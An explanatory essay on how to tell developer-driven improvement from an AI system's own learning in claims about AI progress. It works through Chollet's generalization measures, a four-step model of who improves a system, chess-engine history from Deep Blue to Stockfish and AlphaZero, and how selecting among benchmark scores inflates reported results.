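# Separating developer iteration from autonomous learning in claims about AI progress

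## What separates a system that learns from one that its developers improve?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can improve in two broad ways. In *developer iteration*, people choose changes to the system and install them between periods of use. In *autonomous learning*, the system makes lasting improvements from its own experience, without a person choosing the changes. Either or both can raise a test score, so a higher score alone is poor evidence that AI systems now improve themselves.

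Researchers use the language of self-improvement loosely. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" conflate very different ambitions. Self-improvement in these papers includes both a model rereading its draft to fix an error and an agent rewriting its own code.

Three hypothetical coding agents each solve 40 out of 100 programming tasks in January and 60 in June.

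- Engineers spent the spring rewriting the instructions of the *re-prompted agent*.
- The *note-keeping agent* wrote notes to itself after every task, kept them, and read them before the next one. Nobody edited the notes.
- The *proposing agent* drafted changes to its own tools. An engineer looked through the drafts and installed the ones that seemed best.

The scores are identical, but suppose all the engineers leave in June. The re-prompted agent will presumably still solve about 60 tasks in December. The note-keeping agent may keep improving, or it may fill its notes with bad advice and get worse. The proposing agent will keep producing drafts, but nobody will install them.

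### The parts of an agent

Here, a *model* is a neural network, usually one that takes in and produces text. Its *weights* are the numbers in the network that training sets. A model responds only when something calls it. The software that calls it is the *harness*, which consists of the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop that connects them. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares AI agents on medical tasks, defines an agent as a model together with its harness. Under that definition, the harness controls what the model sees, how the system carries out the model's actions and when the episode ends.

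A *run* is one continuous period of operation or training under fixed conditions. A *release* is a named version that developers publish or deploy. Developer iteration happens between runs or between releases.

A system can learn without any change to its weights. All three agents could have kept the same weights from January to June, since everything that changed was in the harness. Changing the harness can affect performance a great deal. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that one model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 45.9% of the tasks in a software-engineering test under a standard harness and 55.4% under another. Not every harness change moves a score, however. On the task set used in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning an unchanged harness.

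A *held-out test* consists of material that neither the system nor whoever improves it has seen or received scores on. The second half of that definition is easy to overlook, and the reason for it comes from a 2019 paper.

### Two kinds of generalization

Generalizing means handling situations that differ from those encountered before. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet pointed out that this is ambiguous, because the situations could be new to the system alone or also to its developers.

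*System-centric generalization* is the ability of a learning system to handle situations it has not encountered. Chollet's example is an engineer who fits an image classifier on N samples and then counts its errors on other images. This count does not account for any knowledge the engineer built into the algorithm beforehand. *Developer-aware generalization* is the ability of a system to handle situations that are new to both the system and its developer. Chollet's example is an engineer who studies a development set of N samples and then writes a classifier by hand, using fixed rules. The program learns nothing, but its errors on images outside the development set still measure how well the engineer's rules carry over to cases the engineer had not seen.

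Chollet adds that the two notions coincide if the developer counts as part of the system. On that view, the hand-written classifier is the product of a learner, because an engineer studied examples and the program's behaviour changed as a result. If the system excludes the engineer, the same facts involve no learning.

The formal version of the distinction shows where the developer's contribution enters. Let H(s) be the length of the shortest computer program that outputs s, and let H(s | t) be the length of the shortest program that produces s when it has t to work from. Call the shortest program that does well enough on the test the *solution*, and the shortest program that would have done as well as possible in training the *training solution*. Chollet defines the system-centric difficulty of a task as

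H(solution | training solution) / H(solution)

and the developer-aware difficulty as

H(solution | training solution, initial system) / H(solution).

The only addition is the system before training, including everything its developers built into it. In an invented example, the solution takes 1,000 bits to write down, and someone who already has the training solution needs another 600, so the system-centric difficulty is 0.6. If the engineers had built 500 of those 600 bits into the initial system, the developer-aware difficulty would be only 0.1, and the system would have had much less left to work out than its score suggests. No general procedure computes H, so evaluators cannot calculate these quantities for a real system, but the formulas specify what a fair comparison would have to subtract.

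Chollet applies the same reasoning to chess. When a person plays chess well, observers can infer something about that person's general intelligence, because the player had to learn the game. The inference fails for a chess program, whose skill may reflect the intelligence of its makers. Chollet places Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine of 1997, among systems that consist entirely of hard-coded knowledge. Some defenders of AI accuse critics of moving the goalposts whenever they deny that such a program thinks. In Chollet's view, this charge confuses the process of intelligence, which took place in the researchers, with the artifact it produced. Training a program on data does not settle whether the intelligence is its own, since developers can produce skill at a known task with unlimited examples just as they can with unlimited rules.

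The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, applied the developer-aware standard in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its report on a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses with three of the public games in mind, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no harness and 97.1% with a hand-built one. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The foundation concluded that scores from such harnesses mostly reflect the human ingenuity that went into building them, and it keeps these scores off its official leaderboard.

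The developer-aware standard is useful, but it does not identify who improved a system. Suppose the 100 programming tasks were new to everyone in June. The re-prompted agent's score of 60 would then be a case of developer-aware generalization, which static systems can also have, but the engineers would still have made every change. A held-out test measures how far a gain extends, but finding out who produced the gain requires examining the process behind it.

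### The improver and its four acts

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, offer a compact notation for that process. They describe version k of an agent as a model and a harness that operate in an environment. Something about this arrangement changes, and they call it the target, X: it may be a single output, the weights, the harness or the environment. Feedback, Φ, is whatever information guides the change, such as test results or human ratings. The *improver*, I, is the mechanism that turns one version into the next:

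Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

The improver takes version k and the feedback on it, and returns version k+1. The improver has its own index because it can also be changed, which raises questions about recursion. The equation allows the improver to be either a team of engineers or a training algorithm.

The survey's title names two questions that Liu and colleagues treat as independent. "What improves" refers to the target, and "Who drives it" refers to the source of feedback, which may be people, the environment, other AI models, or a feedback mechanism that itself changes over time. The second question is a little too narrow for separating developer iteration from autonomous learning. If an engineer reads automatic test results and rewrites a prompt, the feedback comes from the environment, so the case would look fairly autonomous even though the engineer made the change.

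Their definition of the improver is more helpful. They write that an improver proposes candidate modifications, evaluates them, selects among them and applies the ones selected. Different people or systems may perform these four steps.

| Act | Re-prompted agent | Note-keeping agent | Proposing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | Engineers | The agent | The agent |
| Evaluate it | Engineers, from test results | The agent, from the outcomes of its tasks | Test software and an engineer |
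| Select | Engineers | The agent | An engineer |
| Apply it | Engineers | The harness, automatically | An engineer |

The re-prompted agent is a clear case of developer iteration, and the note-keeping agent is a clear case of autonomous learning. The proposing agent falls between them. Its gain counts as developer iteration under the definition at the start of this section, because a person chose the changes, but that label doesn't show how much of the work the agent did.

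How much the engineer's choice contributed depends on the drafts. Suppose there are ten, one of which would raise the score by 20 points while each of the others would lower it by 5. Installing one at random would lower the score by 2.5 points on average, so improvement depends almost entirely on the selection. Now suppose that test software scores all ten drafts and the engineer always installs the top one. A single line of code could do the same, so the engineer's part in the selection is a formality. Both cases have the same entry in the table. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to ask how often the engineer overruled the test scores and what happened then.

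*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) studies real AI agents that closely resemble the note-keeping agent. They play board games while each model's weights stay frozen. Every game begins in a fresh context, and only an inventory of small programs, written strategies and notes carries over. After a batch of training games, the same model reviews the record, including feedback on the quality of its moves, and proposes a new inventory, which becomes permanent if it passes a set of automatic checks. The researchers then score the agent on separate games whose moves and results it never gets to review.

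Even here, the agent does not perform all four acts. It proposes the revisions, but the researchers wrote the checks that determine which ones are accepted. Those checks catch malformed output and forbidden code but do not test whether a revision helps, so an accepted inventory can make the agent play worse. The researchers also decided to include a reflection phase and chose what evidence it would receive. Autonomous learning of this sort takes place within a setup that people built, and it is hard to see how it could be otherwise for any existing system.

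### Training runs, human ratings and lost sessions

Ordinary training is the most common hard case. Engineers pick an architecture, a body of data and an objective, start the run, and leave it alone for weeks. An optimization algorithm computes each adjustment to the weights from the model's errors. No person inspects or approves the individual adjustments, so software performs all four acts within the run. In Chollet's terms, the training algorithm is the "intelligent system", which updates itself, and the trained network is a "skill program", a frozen record of what the system could do at that moment.

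This counts as autonomous learning with two provisos, one of which concerns the words "from its own experience". A program that plays games against itself generates its own experience, but a language model trained on text that people wrote and engineers collected does so only in a stretched sense. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) grades how automated an improvement loop is by the outside input it still needs: both questions and answers, questions alone, or neither. It also considers whether the loop relies on other models as teachers or judges. Grading the difference this way is a sensible alternative to a yes-or-no answer.

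The other condition is that the engineers leave the run alone. If they watch the score, stop, adjust a setting and start again, each restart is a change that people chose. If they train five models and release the best, people selected the model, even though nobody steered any of the five runs. Developers typically make many such choices between releases, so a gain from one release to the next can be developer iteration even if each training run was learning.

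Papers disagree on whether a system that learns from human ratings counts as improving itself. In the usual arrangement, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is then trained towards answers that the second scores highly. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots, would not count this as self-improvement. Its definition requires that no human write into the weights, the harness or the improvement procedure, and it places at level zero of its scale any workflow whose lasting changes depend on people "intervening or labeling during improvement". By contrast, *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) counts an agent as self-evolving when the agent updates its model or harness from its own interactions or training attempts, and it allows human annotations as additional supervision.

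Of the four acts, a rater who prefers one answer to another takes part only in evaluation, and does not propose, select or apply any change to the weights. Training on ratings can therefore still be autonomous learning on the definition used here, but an honest account must report the human part in evaluation. Zhou and colleagues use the stricter rule because they want their higher levels to credit only what robots achieve without people. However, that rule puts a robot that practises for weeks using a few human labels on the same level as one whose engineers rewrite its code by hand.

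If developers read the model's answers after each round and rewrite the raters' guidelines to push it in a particular direction, they are choosing the change through the raters, at least in outline. Calling the ratings "feedback" would then hide much of the developers' role in the improvement.

An agent may struggle with a task, work out a method, and retain nothing of it when the session closes. Chen and colleagues order such changes by how long they last. A revised answer is lost when the episode ends, an update to the weights during use may last for a session, and changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely. Scales of self-improvement generally put adaptation within one task at or near the bottom. Zhou and colleagues place it at level zero because the improvement ends with the episode.

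Learning that vanishes after a session still has value, and ARC-AGI-3 aims to measure it by counting the moves a player needs to win an unfamiliar game. But such learning cannot explain why a June score exceeds a January score, because the June sessions started from the same state as the January ones. To find out how much learning survives, *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) repeats each experiment with a *reset*, in which the same learner meets the same tasks but the researchers wipe its stored state before each one. If the learner does better without the reset, the advantage must come from what it kept.

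"Lasting" is therefore relative to some reset, and a session can in principle stay open for months before one. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) refers to adaptation "within a reset boundary", so anyone who uses the phrase has to say where the boundary lies. People can also carry learning across a reset. If the note-keeping agent finds a method on Monday and an engineer copies it into the agent's permanent instructions on Tuesday, the agent has become a proposing agent, because a person selected and applied the change it proposed.

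### Where the system ends

All of these verdicts depend on an agreed definition of "the system", as Chollet's remark about including the developer shows. If the system is the whole company, including its engineers, the re-prompted agent's gain counts as the company's own learning. The note-keeping agent learned nothing if the system is only the weights, since they were the same in June as in January. Either definition can be reasonable: an economist might well prefer the company, and a buyer who licenses only the model has reason to care about the weights alone.

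Zhou and colleagues propose a rule for difficult cases in which an improvement loop calls on servers or other models. Under their rule, an outside process belongs to the system when the improvement procedure invokes it and it writes into the state that the system retains. The rule works well for a training server, which is plainly equipment. It fits less well in one of Lenton and colleagues' experiments, in which a small language model (the student) learned by imitating the replies of another model (the teacher), which had read expert guidance that the student never saw. No person chose any change to the student's weights, and the rule would arguably put the teacher inside the system. Yet some of what the student absorbed may have begun as human instructions to the teacher. If the boundary were drawn around the student alone, this would count as teaching from outside, which seems at least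 as accurate a description.

The boundary also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how chain-of-thought, which has a model write out intermediate steps, began as an outside harness around OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI later developed the idea internally and released it as part of its o1 model. The foundation expects other good harness ideas to follow the same route, and it concedes that models on its official leaderboard may be using tools behind the interface, where testers cannot see them. Tests of "the model alone" across several releases may therefore compare a bare network with a network plus work that engineers used to do in the harness.

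Deciding who produced a gain also requires a starting point in time. Zhou and colleagues use the state of the system at the beginning of the period over which someone claims improvement. If that period begins when the note-keeping agent first runs, the gain is the agent's own, but if it begins six months earlier, while engineers were still designing the note-taking routine, the gain is partly theirs.

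On this account, autonomy comes in degrees. Chen and colleagues distinguish three degrees: a person reviews each change, people audit the outcomes of an automatic process and decide what to deploy, or the loop runs with no human review. They place nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed in the middle group. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses six levels for scientific work. The proposing agent would be near level 2, where a system may suggest experiments but depends on substantial human selection. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) instead grades what a deployed system has permission to revise. On that measure, the note-keeping agent has full authority over its notes and none over its weights.

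Single ladders like these lose information. Two systems can share a rung even though people propose revisions in one and select them in the other, and the two would behave quite differently if the people left. A high rung also does not mean a large gain, since a fully autonomous agent can ruin itself. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, which concerns who selects and executes revisions, from effectiveness, which concerns what the revisions achieve.

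It seems better to require what *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires, that any claim of autonomous self-improvement specify how much humans were involved and where. For the proposing agent, the claim might read: "Counting the model and the harness but not the staff, and starting from the January version, the agent proposed every change, test software scored the changes, and one engineer selected and installed them, departing from the test ranking in three of eleven cases." A reader can check this claim, though it is longer than "the agent improved itself by 20 points".

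## Who made chess engines stronger?

Computer chess has examples of developer iteration, autonomous learning and several mixtures of the two, and it is better documented than most branches of AI. A chess program, or *engine*, has two main parts. Its *search* works through possible moves and replies, and its *evaluation function* scores the position at the end of each sequence of moves to estimate which side stands better. An engine can gain strength from a better search, a better evaluation function, or a faster computer that lets the same search go deeper.

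Improving a chess engine involves proposing, evaluating, selecting and applying changes. People and software divided these four tasks differently for IBM's Deep Blue, the open-source engine Stockfish and DeepMind's AlphaZero. Stockfish later incorporated some of what a successor to AlphaZero had learned.

### Deep Blue between its two matches

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996 and lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. Deep Blue's builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, changed much of the machine between the matches. Their 2002 paper, *Deep Blue*, describes the changes, and the English grandmaster Sadler (2024) summarizes it in *Deep Blue rediscovered*. The team increased the number of features in the evaluation function from 6,400 to 8,000 and doubled the number of custom chess chips. They put most of their effort into the evaluation and left the parallel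 search software almost untouched. Hsu (1999) reports in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that the 1997 machine had 480 chips and searched a sustained 200 million positions per second.

Hsu, who designed the chips, traces these priorities to the first match. The score was level after four games, but Kasparov then pinpointed the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. Speed alone was evidently not enough against an opponent who learned, so the team put as much chess knowledge as it could onto the new chip. It also made the chip's weights adjustable from software, where a weight is the number that sets how much a positional feature, such as an exposed king, counts in the evaluation. Hsu remarks that the chip designer therefore did not have to play chess well. He only had to know which features mattered, and somebody else could set the weights.

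According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin did much of that work; IBM employed him full-time from August 1996 to test the machine and develop its chess knowledge. Several other grandmasters also played test games. The programmers wrote visualization software so that Benjamin could analyse alongside a smaller version of the machine. IBM's own history, *Deep Blue*, also lists improved endgame databases and methods for disguising the computer's strategy.

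Software did propose some of the numbers. Sadler mentions tools for tuning the evaluation automatically, and Schaeffer and Plaat report that Gerry Tesauro, an IBM researcher whose backgammon program had reached the level of the best human players, helped, using his neural-network methods. Chollet's description of Deep Blue as pure hard-coded knowledge is therefore slightly too strong. But Deep Blue did not learn from its games against Kasparov. IBM stated on its website at the time that Deep Blue was not a "learning system" and that its developers had to make any changes between games (quoted in yergin, 2005, *A Blast from the past*).

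The match rules permitted such changes. After the 1996 match, Campbell told Horgan, in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, that the team could have patched holes between games but had not, because nobody can test a change thoroughly in a day or two. Hsu writes that in 1997 the team did change the weights of positional features between games. It also fixed a bug that had made Deep Blue play a random, very bad move at the end of the first game, when it ran out of time in an unusual way. Campbell told CIO, in *Twenty years after Deep Blue, what can AI do for us*, that the team had found this bug months earlier and fixed four of the five ways it could happen. It fixed the fifth after game two.

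So people had changed the machine between game one, which it lost, and game six, which it won. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, describes the contest as one human against a machine and its human team. That seems fair for the match as a whole, though the machine was supposed to play alone during each game.

Kasparov suspected that humans had helped Deep Blue during the match. In game two, it passed up a chance to win material and played a quiet bishop move that Kasparov thought only the world's top players could find. Later it missed a draw that he considered easy to see. Schaeffer and Plaat thought the explanation was obvious. The machine spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move, instead of its usual three, because its first choice looked worse as the search went deeper. It missed the draw because the line ran a few moves deeper than it could search.

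According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, IBM replied that people had intervened only between games, to fix bugs, and denied adapting the program to Kasparov's style. Hsu, however, described changing positional weights, which goes further than fixing bugs. The rules allowed it, but adjusting the program after one game against Kasparov to prepare for the next comes close to adapting it to him.

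None of this shows that anyone chose a move for the machine during a game. Kasparov's complaint about the records holds up better. He told Doggers, in *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, that the machine crashed and restarted during play more than once, and that even an expert observer could not know what happened in a restart. IBM released the detailed logs only after it had retired the machine. Releasing them during the match would have left far less to argue about.

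### Measuring strength

Chess players and engines are compared by *Elo* ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64 and a lead of 200 gives 0.76. Only differences matter, since adding 500 to everyone's rating would change no prediction. Turned around, the formula converts a match score E into a rating difference of 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)).

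On that conversion, Deep Blue performed 120 points below Kasparov in 1996 and 58 points above him in 1997. This apparent improvement of almost 180 points rests on only twelve games. Allowing for chance, the 1997 score alone is compatible with anything from roughly 140 points below Kasparov to 310 above. The score also depends on how well Kasparov played. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that the evaluation function had improved the most, but also that Kasparov had prepared poorly and chosen unfamiliar openings, and that he had still played the better chess overall. Nobody ran the 1997 chips with the 1996 evaluation function, or the reverse, over enough games to measure how much each contributed.

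### How Stockfish selects its patches

Volunteers develop Stockfish in public, making very small changes and testing them over very many games. Anyone can write a *patch*, a change to the code, and submit it to Fishtest, the project's testing system. Fishtest then runs games between the patched engine and the current one on computers lent by other volunteers. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, so that a favourable starting position helps both equally.

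Fishtest does not fix the number of games in advance. It uses a *sequential probability ratio test*, which compares two hypotheses as results come in. One hypothesis, H0, might state that the patch gains nothing, and the other, H1, that it gains a specified small amount. Each implies a probability for every possible result. If n_r is the number of times result r has occurred, the *log-likelihood ratio* is

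LLR = Σ n_r × ln(p₁(r) / p₀(r)),

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of that result under H1 and H0. The source file Debian's *SPRT.cpp* computes exactly this sum over wins, losses and draws. Results that are likelier under H1 push it up, and results that are likelier under H0 push it down.

The stopping bounds follow from the error rates the testers will tolerate. Let α be the chance of passing a patch when H0 is true, and β the chance of rejecting it when H1 is true. The test passes the patch when the LLR reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and rejects it when the LLR falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). With both error rates at 5%, the bounds are ln 19 and −ln 19, or about ±2.94, so testing stops once the results are 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. Patches that are clearly bad fail early and use little computing time.

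The probabilities depend on things nobody knows beforehand, such as how often the two engines will draw, so Fishtest uses a generalized version of the test that fills in the unknowns with the values that best fit the results so far. It also defines its hypotheses in *normalized Elo*, as Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains. Normalized Elo takes the amount by which the score exceeds 50%, divides it by the standard deviation of a single game's result, and multiplies by about 347. The same excess counts for more when results vary less, because fewer games are needed to detect it.

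The record of a patch from August 2026, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026), shows the scale. In one test at a very long time control, the patched engine won 36,650 games, lost 36,248 and drew 66,344. The hypotheses were gains of 0 and 2 points of normalized Elo. For small differences, the LLR is approximately

N × (e₁ − e₀) × (ê − (e₀ + e₁)/2) / 347²,

where N is the number of games, e₀ and e₁ are the two hypotheses, and ê is the gain in the results. Here N is 139,242 and ê works out at about 2.28, which gives 2.95, the figure in the log. The patch passed by the narrowest of margins, as patches do when the test stops at the first crossing.

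In ordinary Elo, those results correspond to a gain of about one point. Even this estimate is a little high, because a test that stops when the results look good tends to stop on a lucky streak. The guide *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* warns that the method indicates which hypothesis is closer to the truth and does not measure the gain. Deep Blue's six games were too few to reveal an improvement this small, but Stockfish's developers have accumulated hundreds of such improvements. The 2021 announcement of Stockfish 14 put the engine at least 400 Elo ahead of version 7 from five years earlier, or about 80 points a year.

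In Fishtest, people draft the changes and a statistical rule does most of the selecting, the reverse of the proposing agent in the first section, where software drafted the changes and an engineer chose among them. How much the rule contributes depends on what people submit. In an invented example, contributors propose 1,000 patches, of which 100 give the gain stated in H1 and 900 give nothing. A single test would pass 95 useful patches and 45 worthless ones. A second, independent test would leave about 90 useful patches and two worthless ones. Contributors don't need to be good at guessing which ideas work, provided some do and there is enough computing time to find them.

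People still help select patches, however. The August patch also went through a test of 288,570 games that did not settle whether it gained anything, with an LLR of −0.64 for a gain of 0 to 2 points. The same games gave an LLR of 7.72 under a more lenient pair of hypotheses, used to test only whether the patch avoided a loss. The patch went into the engine after passing two tests at longer time controls. The arithmetic was automatic, but somebody had to judge that an inconclusive result at one time control was acceptable given the results at the others. Maintainers also choose the hypotheses, review the code and merge it.

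Stockfish's patches are developer iteration under the definition in the first section, although their evaluation is largely automatic. If a language model wrote a patch, that would not affect the LLR, which is calculated only from game results. The public log would show who submitted the patch, but it would show that a model wrote it only if the contributor said so.

### AlphaZero and what its makers fixed

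In December 2017, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaZero had learned chess from only the rules and beaten Stockfish. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full account in *Science* in 2018. AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move and an estimate v of the final result. The network's weights start as random numbers, so the program's first games are close to random play.

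Learning proceeds in a loop. For each move, a search of 800 simulated continuations, guided by the network, arrives at better move probabilities than the network gave unaided. The program plays a move in proportion to them and carries on until the game ends with a result z, which is 1, 0 or −1. An optimization algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where π(a) is the probability that the search gave to move a, p(a) is the probability from the network, and θ stands for the weights. The first term trains the network to predict who will win. The second trains it to guess straight away what the search took 800 simulations to find, and the last keeps the weights from growing too large. A better network makes the next search better, which in turn provides better targets for the network.

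AlphaZero's training run lasted about nine hours and 700,000 steps, and it overtook Stockfish after about four hours. The hours understate the computation, because 5,000 of Google's specialized processors were generating games at the same time. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. In the 100-game match reported in the original announcement, it won 28 games and lost none, for a lead of 100 points, though many chess programmers thought the conditions had handicapped Stockfish.

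Within the run, software performed all four acts. Self-play produced the experience, the game results provided the evaluation, and the optimizer computed and applied each change to the weights. An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, generated its games with the best network so far and replaced that network only when a new one won 55% of its test games. DeepMind removed this selection step from AlphaZero, which always used the latest weights. AlphaZero is about as clear a case of autonomous learning as AI offers, and unlike the board-game agents of Singh and colleagues, it changed the network itself.

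Before the run began, however, the engineers had programmed the rules, which the search used to generate legal moves and recognize checkmate. They had also designed the network, the board encoding and the search procedure, chosen the size of the training steps, and supplied the processors. Much of this came from developer iteration on Go programs. The original AlphaGo, from 2016, had learned partly from human games, which the team dropped in the next version. An evaluator who measures progress from the random initial weights would credit the whole gain to the system's learning, while one who measures it from 2016 would give DeepMind's engineers a large share, because they discovered which learning procedure worked.

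In the match, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, on quite different hardware. The result compares two complete systems, so it cannot show that learned chess knowledge is worth 52 points more than handwritten knowledge. Stockfish's developers also appear to have closed the gap soon afterward. According to their January 2020 announcement, Stockfish 11 was 150 Elo stronger than the version AlphaZero had beaten. But gains against other versions of Stockfish may not carry over fully to a very different opponent, and nobody outside DeepMind could rerun the match because the company never released AlphaZero.

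### A learned evaluation inside Stockfish

The two approaches merged in September 2020, when Stockfish 12 added an *efficiently updatable neural network*, or NNUE. The Japanese programmer Yu Nasu had devised the design for shogi, a related board game. The inputs to its large first layer encode which piece stands on which square relative to the king. A move changes only a few of these inputs, so the engine adjusts a running total instead of recomputing the layer. This makes the network fast enough for a search that visits millions of positions per second on an ordinary processor. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* (Doggers) reports an estimated gain of about 130 Elo points over version 11, released less than eight months earlier.

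To train the first of these networks, developers took a vast number of positions, had Stockfish search each one with its handwritten evaluation, and taught the network to predict the resulting scores. The network thus learned to estimate without a search what the old evaluation needed a search to find. An optimizer set all of its weights, but part of the knowledge in them came from two decades of human judgement about pawn structure and king safety, whereas AlphaZero had learned chess from the rules alone.

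For version 14, in 2021, the Stockfish developers changed the source of that knowledge. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project that volunteers began in 2018 to reproduce AlphaZero's method, using self-play games from thousands of home computers. Its team gave the Stockfish developers billions of positions with Leela's evaluations, and the Stockfish developers combined these with positions that Stockfish had evaluated. The developers name this collaboration and a better network design as the two major steps behind version 14. Because both arrived together, the release alone doesn't show how much each one added.

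Who produced this gain depends heavily on what counts as the system. Leela had learned by playing itself, and Stockfish's network learned by imitating Leela. If the system is Stockfish alone, it therefore learned from an outside source. People chose which engine to imitate, the mix of data and the network's architecture. An optimizer set the weights, and the finished network then had to pass Fishtest like any other patch. Autonomous learning here took place within one step of developer iteration.

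In version 16.1, released in February 2024, Stockfish's developers removed the handwritten evaluation and left only the learned one. This took decades of chess knowledge out of the code. Some of that knowledge may survive in the network through the training data, but nobody can now point to the lines of code that contain it.

Automated tuning blurs the line in a smaller way. Stockfish's search contains many numerical constants, such as how much less deeply to examine an unpromising move. Instead of guessing better values, a developer can run a procedure called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation on Fishtest. For each constant, the procedure picks a random direction, up or down. One copy of the engine plays with all the constants shifted in the chosen directions, another plays with all of them shifted the opposite way, and the procedure then moves every constant slightly towards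 the winner. If Δ is the list of directions, r the result and a the step size, the update is

θ ← θ + a × r × Δ.

A single game result gives very weak evidence about any one constant, but over tens of thousands of games the useful shifts add up and the useless ones cancel out. A person chooses which constants to tune and for how long, and software proposes the values. The new values then go through the usual test. Such a patch can appear in the log under one developer's name even when it changes dozens of numbers that no person picked.

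### Old engines, new engines and computing time

Engines also grew stronger because computers did. Chess offers an unusually simple way to separate that from better software, since an old release still runs. The rating list that Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, announces adjusts all thinking times to the speed of one reference processor, so that an engine tested on a faster machine gets less time. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates many releases of Stockfish side by side at short, long and very long time controls:

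| Release | Published | Short | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 9 | February 2018 | 3083 | 3289 | 3397 |
| Stockfish 11 | January 2020 | 3158 | 3383 | 3440 |
| Stockfish 12 | September 2020 | 3326 | 3488 | 3530 |
| Stockfish 14 | July 2021 | 3409 | 3556 | 3563 |
| Stockfish 17 | September 2024 | 3522 | 3617 | 3638 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | 3553 | 3627 | 3665 |

Differences within a column come from the software. Eight years of development, from version 9 to version 18, added 470 points at the short time control, 338 at the long one and 268 at the very long one. More thinking time has much the same effect as a faster computer, so the figures imply that fast hardware helps the old release more than the new one. Software and hardware partly substitute for each other, so the measured contribution of better software depends on the computing time allowed, and is almost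 twice as large at the short time control as at the very long one. About a third of the gain at each time control came with version 12 and its neural network.

The table also shows how much a headline figure depends on the test. Stockfish announced a gain of "up to 46" points for version 18 over version 17, while the index lists 31, 10 and 27. Both can be right, because very strong engines draw most games from balanced positions, which compresses the differences between them, and developers get larger differences by starting from openings that already favour one side. "Up to" also means that the figure is the best result from several conditions. The same caution applies to the latest major release, Stockfish 19, which Stockfish reports as up to 44 points stronger than version 18. Its release entry, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026), is dated 5 September 2026.

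Another measure of progress in software is how much computing it saves. The Stockfish project estimates that upgrading from version 14 to version 17 lets a user analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. The releases are 38 months apart, so better software had the same effect as a computer whose speed doubled about every 15 months. The project also estimated that version 11, running on a four-core processor, could play on par with the human champion using a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke slowed modern Stockfish to the speeds of old machines. He concluded that it would have matched the Deep Blue of 1997 on a desktop computer from 1994, which means the supercomputer was necessary only because nobody yet knew how to write such an efficient program.

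Experiments like these need little more than the old files and time. Each development version of Stockfish comes from a patch recorded with its author, its date and usually the games that justified it. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260419-1026* (2026) describes how every such version plays 20,000 games against Stockfish 14, a fixed opponent. Anyone who doubts that a patch helped can remove it and replay the games. The result of a game is also beyond dispute, which is rarely true of the quality of an essay or a medical answer.

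Patches interact, so a change that adds two points in March may add nothing by June if another change has made it redundant. The gains in the log will therefore not add up to the gain between two releases, but an evaluator can measure the discrepancy by playing the releases against each other. Nobody can now do this with the 1996 and 1997 versions of Deep Blue, because IBM retired the machine after the 1997 match.

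## How does repeated testing by developers inflate benchmark scores?

Stockfish's developers try many patches, but Fishtest plays new games to test each one. Most AI benchmarks instead use a fixed set of questions, and developers score version after version of a system on it. Even if the system never trains on the questions, information about them can reach it because developers see the scores and keep the versions that score best.

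Suppose a laboratory has 27 variants of a model, each of which would answer exactly half of all possible questions of some kind correctly. It tests them on 500 such questions and releases the variant with the highest score. By chance alone, each score varies with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022,

or about 2.2 percentage points. If the variants' errors are independent, the highest of 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. The laboratory can therefore expect to announce roughly 54.5% for a model whose true accuracy is 50%, and on 500 new questions the same model will average 50%.

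This effect is usually called the *winner's curse*. Nobody in the example cheated or improved anything. The 4.5 points came only from the laboratory selecting a lucky score, so they should be credited to neither the engineers nor the system. The arithmetic is the same if an agent tries the variants instead of a person.

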